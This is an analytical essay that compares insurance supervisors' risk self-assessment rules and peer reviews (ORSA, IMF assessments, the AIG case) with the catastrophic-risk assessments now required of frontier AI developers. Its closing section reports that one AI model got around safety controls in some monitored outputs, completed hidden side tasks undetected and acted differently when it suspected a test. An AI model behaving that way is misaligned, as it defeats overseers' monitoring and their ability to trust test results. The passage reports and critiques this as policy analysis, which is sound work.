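The IAIS uses its Targeted Jurisdictional Assessments, which cover standards connected with systemic risk, to look for evidence supporting the answers. The IAIS's *Report on the second Targeted Jurisdictional Assessment* (March 2026) covers Australia, Bermuda, Italy, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Their supervisors oversee ten IAIGs in total. The assessors graded 23 standards, eight of them from Principle 16 and its ComFrame additions. The IAIS chose standards on which countries had done worst in its first round, so the assessors could expect to find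 gaps.

The assessors started with questionnaires, then studied the answers and supporting documents. From September to December 2024 they questioned the supervisors in virtual meetings and had access to confidential material. A panel of senior IAIS representatives compared the draft reports to check that the assessors had treated the six jurisdictions consistently. The published report shows each jurisdiction's overall mix of grades, but not its grade on each standard.

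The six jurisdictions received 24 grades on ComFrame's four liquidity standards (CF 16.9.a to d): 15 Observed, four Largely Observed, three Partly Observed and two Not Observed. Three jurisdictions were Observed on all four standards, so the other three had only three Observed grades among their twelve. Some jurisdictions did not enforce stress tests across the whole group or make IAIGs hold enough liquid assets. Most did well on plans for raising money, but three needed better rules or supervision for the annual report.

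Most of the six were rated Observed or Largely Observed for requiring IAIGs to have recovery plans (CF 16.15.a). Only four had a working requirement for other insurers to consider how they would recover (16.15), and one of those applied it to every insurer. The assessors found that more work was needed on the information systems that support recovery plans (CF 16.15.b), and some supervisors still had to develop ways of checking these systems.

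Under South African law, several ComFrame standards could apply to the country's two IAIGs only if the authorities designated those groups as systemically important, and they had designated neither.

The report also gives a rare example of a recovery plan in use. In 2021 Bermuda's supervisor asked a high-risk insurance group to write one. After the supervisor took further measures, the group carried out one of the plan's options and its solvency indicators improved. This is encouraging because the group had worked out the option before it needed it. But the supervisor's other measures may have caused the improvement, and the IAIS does not name the group or say how much its solvency improved. This is also only one case, and the IAIS chose it as an example.

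### The first ten markets

The first round, described in the IAIS's *Report on the Targeted Jurisdictional Assessment* (2023), covered larger markets: the United States and Canada, five in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands), and Japan, Hong Kong and mainland China. The assessors graded these markets against 39 standards as of the end of March 2022, and visited in person where they could.

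All ten supervisors could show that they regularly reviewed insurers' ERM frameworks and ORSAs, and all ten were rated at least Largely Observed on detailed liquidity management for insurers in general. Almost all required insurers to evaluate their recovery options, and every jurisdiction that oversaw an IAIG was rated at least Largely Observed on the IAIG's recovery plans. The second group did somewhat worse on both subjects despite having almost three more years to prepare. The first group had more of the world's largest insurers, which gave its supervisors more reason to build these systems early.

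For some standards, the assessors checked whether a jurisdiction had the precise requirement in the text. All ten jurisdictions required insurers to manage the risk that banks and other counterparties might default, for instance by limiting exposures. But nine missed the top grade on Standard 16.6, mostly because they did not explicitly require insurers to state how much of this risk they would accept. In one jurisdiction, every IAIG had written such a statement although no regulation required it.

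Only two of the ten jurisdictions explicitly required underwriting policies to address links between the insured risks and the economy, as set out in standard 16.7. The others discussed the subject with insurers, but not systematically. In the 2024 peer review, most authorities were rated Observed on 16.7, and it was among the standards with the best results. The two reviews covered different groups and dates, but seven of the ten jurisdictions took part in both, at least through some of their authorities. The results may differ partly because an official filling in a questionnaire could reasonably count a general underwriting rule, while an assessor checking the text would look for a mention of the economy.

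The stricter reading is better for finding missing rules, but it can also lead reviewers to mark down a supervisor that gets the same result through conversation. The case for visits is stronger under a neighbouring principle, which requires insurers to publish useful information about their liquidity. In the second round, three of the six jurisdictions had a law on this but could not show that anyone checked what insurers published, which reviewers would have missed by reading the legislation alone.

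The IAIS followed up on the first ten jurisdictions in 2023 and 2025. Its *2025 progress monitoring of the implementation of the Holistic Framework supervisory material* (2026) describes considerable progress on recovery planning and further steps on liquidity, many of which had yet to take effect. For this exercise, the IAIS returned to relying on the jurisdictions' own reports and did not change any grades.

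### Assessments on request

A member that wants a fuller review can volunteer for the IAIS's *Member Assessment Programme*. Assessors review one jurisdiction against every principle, partly on site, and make recommendations as an IMF team would. The IAIS has completed six of these assessments since 2019, and at that pace reaching all its members would take well over a century.

The IAIS (2025) assessed Oman's observance of the Insurance Core Principles at the request of the country's supervisor. The assessment ran from April 2024 to June 2025 and included two weeks in Muscat, and the assessors met insurers, auditors and government officials as well as the supervisor's staff. They graded five principles Observed, eight Largely Observed, ten Partly Observed and one Not Observed, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *IAIS assesses as good Oman's observance of Insurance Core Principles*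 (2025). Group supervision was graded Not Observed because an insurance group had only recently formed in Oman and the supervisor had no framework for it. Reforms were already under way for many of the ten Partly Observed principles.

The IAIS called Oman's results a good level of observance, although Oman had one of the two best grades on only 13 of 24 principles, compared with 23 for France. The *Times of Oman* headline "Oman among top 5 countries in insurance core compliance" (2025) implies a ranking, but Oman was simply the fifth country to go through the programme. A government can evidently gain some prestige from volunteering, whatever its grades. That may encourage others to volunteer, and unlike the peer review, the programme produces a detailed public report.

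The most recent volunteer was Costa Rica, where the IAIS (2026) spent two weeks in August 2025 and published its findings the following July.

The assessors in Oman, the experts in the 2024 peer review and the assessors in both targeted rounds all used the 2019 text of the principles, so none of their grades covers the broader recovery duty added in December 2024. Authorities in the peer review failed the earlier, milder version of that duty more often than any other requirement.

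## Does the standard change what countries and insurers do?

Insurance Core Principle 16 has probably helped ORSA rules to spread, but there is little evidence on whether those rules make insurers less likely to fail. The clearest example of a country changing its rules is the United States, which adopted an ORSA requirement after a critical IMF assessment, although its regulators had already begun a reform programme. In studies, insurers with enterprise risk management tend to be worth more and have steadier share prices, but this may be because well-run firms adopt it first.

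### Why countries follow a rule nobody can enforce

The IAIS has little power over its own members, most of which skipped the 2024 peer review despite its by-laws. Countries have more reason to care about an FSAP, because investors and other governments can read the results if the country publishes them. The IMF's *Review of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2014) reports that countries carry out a high share of FSAP recommendations and that there is evidence of an effect on markets, but the IMF was judging its own programme. It also noted that assessments sometimes help officials win support for changes they were already planning, and a count of completed recommendations would include those changes.

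Countries that borrow from the IMF or World Bank face stronger pressure to act on recommendations. The two institutions' *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009) includes a review by an outside consultant, Larry Promisel, who found that countries were more likely to act when an IMF programme or World Bank loan included the recommendations. Most of the countries with the largest insurance markets do not borrow from either institution.

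The Financial Stability Board puts pressure on countries that don't need a loan. According to the IMF, the Board listed about 60 jurisdictions with large financial sectors and asked them to accept assessments on selected principles for banking, securities and insurance. The Board considers only the grades from these assessments. A jurisdiction that falls short has to discuss remedies with the Board. If it refuses or makes too little progress, the Board labels it "non compliant". The IMF and World Bank stay out of this process because it is coercive.

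This pressure does seem to get countries assessed. The average number of graded insurance assessments per FSAP rose from almost none in the IMF's 2008 financial year to 0.7 in 2012, then fell to 0.5. The IAIS and other bodies were also revising their standards in those years, which gave countries another reason to ask for new grades. The Board chose principles on cooperation and information-sharing between supervisors, so a country could probably satisfy the Board without having an ORSA rule.

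Supervisors may also want their counterparts abroad to accept their work. The European Union can declare another country's insurance rules equivalent to Solvency II, which spares insurers some duplicate requirements. Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* reported that American regulators believed their new ORSA law would help them reach equivalence. In ThinkAdvisor's *Got Solvency?* (2012), the consulting firm Towers Watson noted that the regulators were also seeking international acknowledgement under Principle 16. The regulators denied that the ORSA had grown out of European concerns.

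Foreign insurers can also use an unfavourable assessment to press a government to change its rules. In January 2013, seven trade organisations from the United States, Bermuda and Japan welcomed the IMF's assessment of Brazil in a joint statement published by Insurance Journal. Brazil required insurers to pass a share of their business to local reinsurers and restricted reinsurance between companies in the same group. The IMF had recommended lifting such limits, and the trade organisations urged the government to follow its advice.

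The statement shows that companies read these assessments and quote them to governments, but it does not show that Brazil acted because of them. The trade bodies were also asking for access to Brazil's market. Foreign reinsurers can earn money from that access but would gain much less from better ORSAs at their Brazilian competitors, so this kind of lobbying is likely to do more for the principles on reinsurance than for Principle 16.

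Research on soft law (rules without legal force) helps explain the pattern. In *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* (2012), the legal scholar Chris Brummer argues that financial standards can still influence countries because those that ignore them risk their reputation, access to markets and standing in international institutions. The political scientist Andrew Walter studied East Asian countries that promised to adopt international standards after the 1997–98 crisis. In *Governing Finance* (2008), he describes "mock compliance", in which a government adopts a rule but lets firms carry on much as before. He expects this where real compliance is expensive for domestic firms and hard for outsiders to observe.

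Anyone can check whether a country has an ORSA rule, but usually only the supervisor and the insurer see the ORSAs themselves. International pressure should therefore be better at producing ORSA rules than good ORSAs.

### Top marks a year after AIG

American International Group (AIG), a holding company whose subsidiaries sold insurance in the United States and abroad, suffered major losses at an affiliate that dealt in capital markets. In September 2008 the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve came to its aid. *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls this aid one of the government's largest investments in a private institution since the crisis began.

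Eleven months later, American insurance regulators assessed themselves to prepare for the country's first FSAP. They used the 2003 principles, which were numbered differently from today's. Principle 17 covered group-wide supervision and Principle 18 risk management. In the NAIC's *IMF Financial Sector Assessment Program Self Assessment of IAIS Insurance Core Principles* (2009), the regulators graded themselves Observed on both. The NAIC described the overall result as "wide observance" of the principles, ThinkAdvisor reported.

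The regulators were much less confident in the text under these two grades. Under Principle 18, supervisors were to require insurers to recognise, assess and manage their risks. The regulators wrote that they did not explicitly require insurers to have comprehensive risk management policies and systems, but that they reviewed insurers' systems during inspections, which took place at least every five years. On groups, they listed the forms that insurers had to file about their owners and affiliates. They added that because of "recent events" a working group was studying whether they needed new requirements for whole groups, including on capital.

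Two outside assessors arrived in November 2009, and the IMF published their full assessment in May 2010 at the request of the US authorities. It published a summary, *IAIS Insurance Core Principles Report on Standards and Codes* (2010), in July. The assessors agreed with much of the self-assessment. They found that observance was generally high and thought that strong regulation had helped insurers through the crisis. In 2008, the capital of only 3% of insurers fell to the levels at which regulators intervene.

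They disagreed about group supervision. American supervisors did not assess the financial condition of an insurer's whole group and lacked complete consolidated data. Someone who examined only AIG's insurers could easily have missed how much danger the rest of the group was in. The assessors concluded that group supervision needed significant development.

In their reply, the US authorities argued that the IMF had gone beyond the principle and judged them against a model of group supervision that the IAIS was still discussing. They had a point, since the old principle asked only for supervision "on a solo and a group-wide basis". But supervising a group seems to require assessing its finances.

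The gap on risk management was smaller. The IMF found that thorough inspections essentially achieved the aim of Principle 18, even without a formal requirement. It still recommended one, because insurers' own risk management was becoming more important.

The regulators' self-assessment openly describes both gaps, so they do not seem to have hidden anything. They erred in the grading, giving themselves full credit for methods they thought were adequate. An outsider who read the text closely could have found the weakness that AIG had just exposed, but the grades did not show it.

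### How the United States came to require an ORSA

The IMF recommended requiring insurers to have comprehensive risk management policies and systems. The recommendation did not mention an ORSA. The NAIC voted in November 2011 to introduce one and adopted a model law in September 2012. Under this law, insurers must maintain a risk management framework and carry out an ORSA at least once a year, and again if their risks change significantly. The law took effect in January 2015.

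*Focus On International Standards* (2015), a briefing by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, describes the ORSA law and earlier changes to group supervision as responses to the IMF's criticism. The order of events fits this account, but the regulators had other reasons to act.

They had begun their reform programme, the Solvency Modernization Initiative, in 2008 (NAIC 2013). It included a review of international developments from the start, so the IAIS's work may have influenced the programme before any IMF assessor arrived. The NAIC (2023) attributes the ORSA to the financial crisis, which had shown that regulators needed to assess the holding company and its effect on the insurer. There was also a foreign model to copy. British regulators had required something similar since 2005 and the EU had taken up the idea, according to *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, a position paper from the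 American trade body NAMIC.

Recognition abroad was probably a weaker motive for the industry as a whole, since American insurers earned only 6.5% of their premiums outside the country, according to the 2009 self-assessment. Recognition mattered much more to the few large groups with European business.

Advice that had less support at home is one test of the IMF's influence. In 2010 the IMF recommended fixed terms for state insurance commissioners, so that governors could not dismiss them at will, and more independent funding for their departments. It had to repeat both recommendations in its *Detailed Assessment of Observance on Insurance Core Principles* (2015). These reforms would have required politicians to give up some power. On corporate governance, the NAIC compared American rules with the international principles and was prepared to write down its reasons wherever it preferred its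 own approach. It decided to make insurers report on their governance each year, but Eversheds Sutherland note that it explicitly rejected setting governance standards.

The IMF thus seems to have had the most influence where regulators already wanted a change and could make much of it themselves. Its criticism may have sped up or strengthened the ORSA law, but the United States would probably have adopted some version of it anyway.

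An NAIC model law does not bind anyone until a state enacts it. Carrier Management (2013) reported the GAO's finding that most states had yet to adopt the post-crisis revisions. The NAIC then made the ORSA law a condition of accreditation, with a deadline of January 2018. Every state was accredited, which allowed other states to rely on its solvency supervision instead of doing their own. If a state lost accreditation, insurers based there could face extra checks wherever else they did business. The IAIS has nothing comparable, so the strongest pressure on states to adopt the ORSA came from within the United States.

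When the IMF returned in late 2014, it rated the United States "Largely Observed" on Principle 16, although the ORSA law was still weeks from taking effect. The IMF expected the law to cover insurers with more than 90% of premiums and thought it would meet several missing requirements "in spirit". It also recommended that regulators consider requiring an ORSA from every insurer, in proportion to the insurer's size. In 2023 the NAIC still described the law as applying to large and medium-size insurers.

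The next IMF review, in 2020, was targeted and did not include a full set of grades. *United States*, the IMF's technical note from that review, cites the country's performance in 2015 as part of the reason. The American ORSA thus contributed to a lighter review through a grade that the IMF had awarded before any insurer was legally required to do an ORSA.

### What the assessors missed before 2008

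Adopting a rule does little good if the assessment behind it misses the main risks. In a review for the IMF and World Bank, Promisel looked for such omissions in the FSAPs of 31 countries, most of them from just before or during the crisis. Fourteen of the countries had since needed IMF support. Only four of the 31 assessments graded insurance supervision, so his findings are mainly about banks.

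The most obvious failure was that participation was voluntary and neither the United States nor China had yet had an FSAP. Promisel also doubted that the usual methods would have detected the problems in American subprime mortgages, though assessors might have noticed how fast mortgage lending was growing.

Where assessments had taken place, they mostly covered the right subjects but not in enough depth. Every FSAP included stress tests, but these gave little insight into the coming crisis. Some tests assumed much milder shocks than those that occurred, and some left out liquidity, concentrated property lending or banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles. Promisel says the scenarios were mild because national authorities worried that a frightening one might start a run on the banks, and because assessors found it difficult to imagine severe events.

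An insurer's board may choose mild scenarios in its ORSA because it does not want to alarm its supervisor, or because it has never experienced anything worse. This is a good argument for common stress tests set by the supervisor and for reverse stress tests, which start from the insurer's failure and work back to what could cause it.

Many of the reports were also too polite. They tended to open with something positive and sometimes left serious concerns out of the summary. In 2006, assessors did point out that Irish banks relied on capital markets for 30% of their funding, among the highest shares in the EU, and that this money could disappear in a crisis. Their warning did not prevent the Irish banking crisis two years later.

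Promisel contrasts Estonia's response with that of a country he does not name. Estonia helped choose the subjects of its assessment, acted on the recommendations, and then withstood trouble that began in a small bank. The other country insisted on a narrow assessment and ignored advice to build up bank capital. By 2009 it was in a serious crisis and was hurriedly adopting laws that the assessors had recommended. Promisel accepts that the crisis might have happened even if the country had followed the advice, though perhaps with less damage. Two cases cannot establish that the advice worked, especially since a government that takes assessors seriously probably supervises its banks better in other ways.

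### Do better grades mean sounder firms?

Economists have tested this on banks, which have their own international standards, the Basel Core Principles. In *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2010), Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared countries' compliance grades with the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries.

They measured soundness with a Z-score, which is a bank's capital plus its average profit, both as a share of its assets, divided by how much that profit usually varies. A bank with capital of 8%, an average profit of 1% and a typical variation of 1.5% has a Z-score of 6. To wipe out its capital, its profit would have to fall below average by six times the typical variation.

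Neither the overall grades nor the grades for particular groups of principles were robustly related to banks' Z-scores. The researchers also found no relationship for whole banking systems.

*Banking on the Principles* (2008), an earlier study by the same two economists and Thierry Tressel, was somewhat more encouraging. It used a rating agency's judgement of banks' financial strength instead of Z-scores. Banks had better ratings in countries that did well on the principles about reporting accurate information to supervisors and the market. So the result depends partly on how researchers measure soundness.

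The later study does not prove that good supervision is useless. A country may tighten its rules because its banks are weak, which would hide any benefit in the comparison. A Z-score can also look excellent in the years before a crisis, when profits are high and steady. And four or five grades capture little of the difference between two supervisors.

These studies also concern banks, which can fail within days when depositors run, while most insurers get into trouble more slowly. An insurance supervisor who reads a good ORSA may therefore have more time to act than a banking supervisor would. But the claim that high grades on the Insurance Core Principles lead to safer insurers needs evidence from insurance, and the results for banks give no reason to assume the claim is true.

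### Does risk management make insurers safer?

Research on insurers looks mostly at firms that chose to adopt enterprise risk management (ERM). The best-known study is *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011) by Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg. They searched the filings and press coverage of more than a hundred listed American insurers for signs of an ERM programme, such as the appointment of a chief risk officer. Tobin's Q, which is roughly a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets, was about 20% higher for insurers with ERM than for those without.

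Because better firms might be the first to adopt ERM, Hoyt and Liebenberg jointly estimated which insurers adopt it and how much adopters are worth, to separate the effect of ERM from the kind of firm that chooses it. This is better than simply comparing adopters with other insurers, but it works only if the model captures the important differences between firms. For example, good managers may both set up a risk committee and price policies well, and researchers cannot observe good management directly.

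The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Suppose an insurer has assets of 100, owes 80 and has shares worth 25, so that its Tobin's Q is 1.05. To raise that by 20%, to 1.26, its shares would have to be worth 46, an increase of more than 80%. A risk management programme seems unlikely to raise a company's share price that much, so at least part of the difference probably comes from other ways in which firms that adopt ERM differ from those that don't.

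In *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (2011), Michael McShane, Anil Nair and Elzotbek Rustambekov studied the quality of risk management as well as its adoption, using the scores that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave 82 insurers. Value rose with the score up to the level of good traditional risk management, where a firm controls each risk separately. Insurers that earned higher scores for managing all their risks together were not worth any more. This is a difficulty for Principle 16, which asks insurers to take that extra step.

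An insurer can raise its value to shareholders by taking more risk, while its policyholders mainly want it to survive. *The Impact of Enterprise Risk Management on the Marginal Cost of Reducing Risk* (2014), by David Eckles, Hoyt and Steve Miller, comes closer to measuring what policyholders care about. It found that American insurers' share prices became less volatile after they adopted ERM, and that the effect grew over time. The insurers also earned more profit for the risk they took. This is evidence that ERM changes how insurers behave, but a steady share price is only a rough guide to whether an insurer will be able to pay claims in thirty years.

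All of these insurers adopted ERM without an ORSA law requiring it. Such a law mainly affects insurers that had not adopted ERM. They may have the most to gain because they start from a lower level, or they may do the minimum because they never wanted ERM.

The American law exempts smaller insurers. In 2012, the NAIC planned to set the limit at $500 million of annual premiums. Researchers could test the law's effect by comparing insurers just above the limit with those just below it, before and after 2015. The two groups should be similarly well run, so a difference that appeared only after 2015 would be fairly good evidence that the law caused it.

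Even this design would have trouble detecting a drop in failures, because insurers rarely fail. Suppose a country has 300 insurers that must do an ORSA, and each has a 0.2% chance of failing in a given year. On average, six would fail in ten years, or three if the ORSA halved the risk. But if the ORSA had no effect, there would still be about a 15% chance of three or fewer failures. Researchers would need data from several countries or several decades, and many other rules would change in the meantime.

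### Is the ORSA a paper exercise?

Critics worry that self-assessment turns into paperwork. An insurer can describe its committees, list its risks, report that its capital is adequate and submit much the same document the following year, without changing any decisions. The first American trial partly supported this concern. Between five and ten insurance groups took part. ThinkAdvisor reported that some sent detailed confidential information while others supplied only "rote data". The NAIC's staff struggled to compare the results and planned to ask for more, and one insurer complained about the cost.

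Practitioners acknowledge this danger. *Communicating the Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2016), a paper by the property insurers' trade body PCI and the risk managers' society RIMS, notes that many companies report their main risks on charts that barely change from one period to the next. Directors then begin to treat the reports as routine.

But the same paper argues that the ORSA is a remedy for this. Writing the first one often reveals risks that nobody had identified or measured, and processes that exist only in part. Later reports let a company check its progress. The format is flexible, so an insurer can build the report around the way it already works. A supervisor can also tell from the report whether managers take risk seriously or are doing only what the rules require.

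These benefits are plausible, and some contributors work at insurers and know the process first-hand. But the paper says only that "many" insurers found the work worthwhile. It doesn't say how many, or name an insurer that dropped a product, bought reinsurance or cut a dividend because of its ORSA. Trade bodies don't usually praise regulation, which makes their support more convincing, but insurers may well prefer a flexible report to a stricter capital rule. PCI and RIMS also concede that an ORSA doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid losses.

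The NAIC expects the ORSA to give regulators a better view of an insurer's ability to withstand financial stress, which would be useful even if the insurer learned nothing from writing it. This benefit depends on supervisors being able to find the weak points in a report. In 2015 the IMF told American regulators to review whether they had enough expertise for the ORSA, and suggested inspecting larger insurers more often than every five years.

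The dispute is harder to settle because ORSA reports are confidential, so researchers cannot check their quality. Before the American law passed, Steve Broadie of the trade body PCI told ThinkAdvisor that the ORSA would be worthwhile only if insurers' most sensitive information had strong protection.

Supervisors could do that check themselves. Whenever an insurer fails or nearly fails, its supervisor could check whether the last few ORSAs mentioned the risk that caused the trouble, how large a loss the insurer assumed, and what the board did about it. The supervisor could do the same for similar insurers that survived, and publish the results without naming anyone. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence of whether the ORSA is a paper exercise than the opinions of the people who write the reports.

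## What risk self-assessments must frontier AI developers make today?

Developers of the most capable AI models must assess catastrophic risks under EU and Californian law, and from 1 January 2027 under New York law too. They publish part of what they find, whereas usually only the insurer and its supervisor see an ORSA. The EU has the strongest powers to check the assessments and demand changes. International commitments on assessing catastrophic risks are voluntary, and no official body grades the companies or the countries that regulate them.

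### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

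The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

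Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework for handling systemic risk and applies it to each model before launch. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk, it defines tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and decides in advance what would make the risk acceptable. The Code sets no common level of acceptable risk, so each company sets its own, much as an insurer sets its own risk appetite.

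The company reports the results to the Commission's AI Office and generally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. In most cases it must also have qualified outsiders test the model. The public may see only a summary.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

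### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU threshold) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company with an equally large model and revenue of $400 million must publish some basic facts about the model, but not a risk assessment.

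The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A hundred separate incidents with one death each would not count. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
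- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, and review it at least once a year. When it launches a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outsiders were involved in the assessments. It must also assess the risks of using models inside the company and send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

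The Office must review developers' incident reports, but it has no duty to review their risk summaries and cannot order a developer to redo one. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer risks a penalty if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The developer may loosen that framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

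An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a risk framework and follow it, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes aligned the law with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats some of the Californian wording.

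The biggest difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services, already the group-wide supervisor of the insurer MetLife, will have broad powers to write and enforce rules for AI developers. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and pay towards the cost of oversight. According to BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

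The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only an act of Congress or a court ruling could override these two. In January 2025, Trump had also revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government.

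### China and South Korea

Since August 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A national standard lists 31 risks to consider, mostly about content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The authorities can order corrections or suspend a service. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and weapons but is not binding.

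South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer in scope to the American laws. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

### International commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which California's law does not require. The commitments are voluntary, and by the end of 2025 only about a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework.

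The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Developers answer questions on seven subjects, including how they identify risks and who in the organisation is responsible for them, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Like the IAIS peer review, the framework relies on self-description, but no panel of experts scores the answers.

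Nine national governments and the EU launched an international network of public AI institutes in November 2024. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network does not regulate anyone or assess how well its members do their jobs.

Newer agreements have not filled that role. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel summarises research but does not prescribe policy. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made voluntary promises to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

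The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. They must have measures for assessing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on what they have done. The treaty is not specifically about frontier models and has no system of grades.

Private groups grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index, and no company scored higher than C+ in the December 2025 edition. A company can ignore such a grade more easily than a bank or insurer can ignore its supervisor.

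### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

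Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, containing test results and a decision on whether they change its view of the risk. The full argument is in a separate risk report, which covers all its models and appears less often. The November rating was therefore an update to a risk report from August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, explains that the company also has a compliance framework covering both California's law and the EU Code.

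Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that a model with access to sensitive systems could act on its own, hide what it is doing, and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The report makes eight claims about this danger, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that a severe hidden flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If such a flaw did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

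These phrases are compatible with very different levels of risk. As an invented example, suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that the flaw exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 70% chance that safeguards stop it from causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.6%. If the figures are instead 5% and 55%, which also fit the phrases, the risk is about 2.3%, nearly four times as high.

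The August report raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The August report also covered Model 2, a more powerful internal model that an assessment made only at launch would have missed, because the company did not plan to release it.

The September release of Mythos 5.1 tested the first of the eight claims. The model was among the best Anthropic had tried at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. Anthropic kept the rating at low. Its monitoring had found the model getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, apparently to finish users' tasks rather than for aims of its own.

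Test results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret because the model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour. The omission is serious because a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is reassuring only if the model behaves much the same outside them. Anthropic did acknowledge that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety.

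The writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the low rating for misalignment but disputed a different decision, about Anthropic's threshold for models that could dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold because AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of AI progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In November, it again decided that its new model did not cross the threshold.

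A few days earlier, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR and Anthropic may not have measured exactly the same thing, but when the central estimate is so close to the threshold and the range extends well past it, the decision depends heavily on the company's own judgement.

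Anthropic can also change its thresholds. In its August report, it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make these weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but it resembles the invented insurer's option of lowering its capital floor from 140% to 110%.

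### Who checked Anthropic's work

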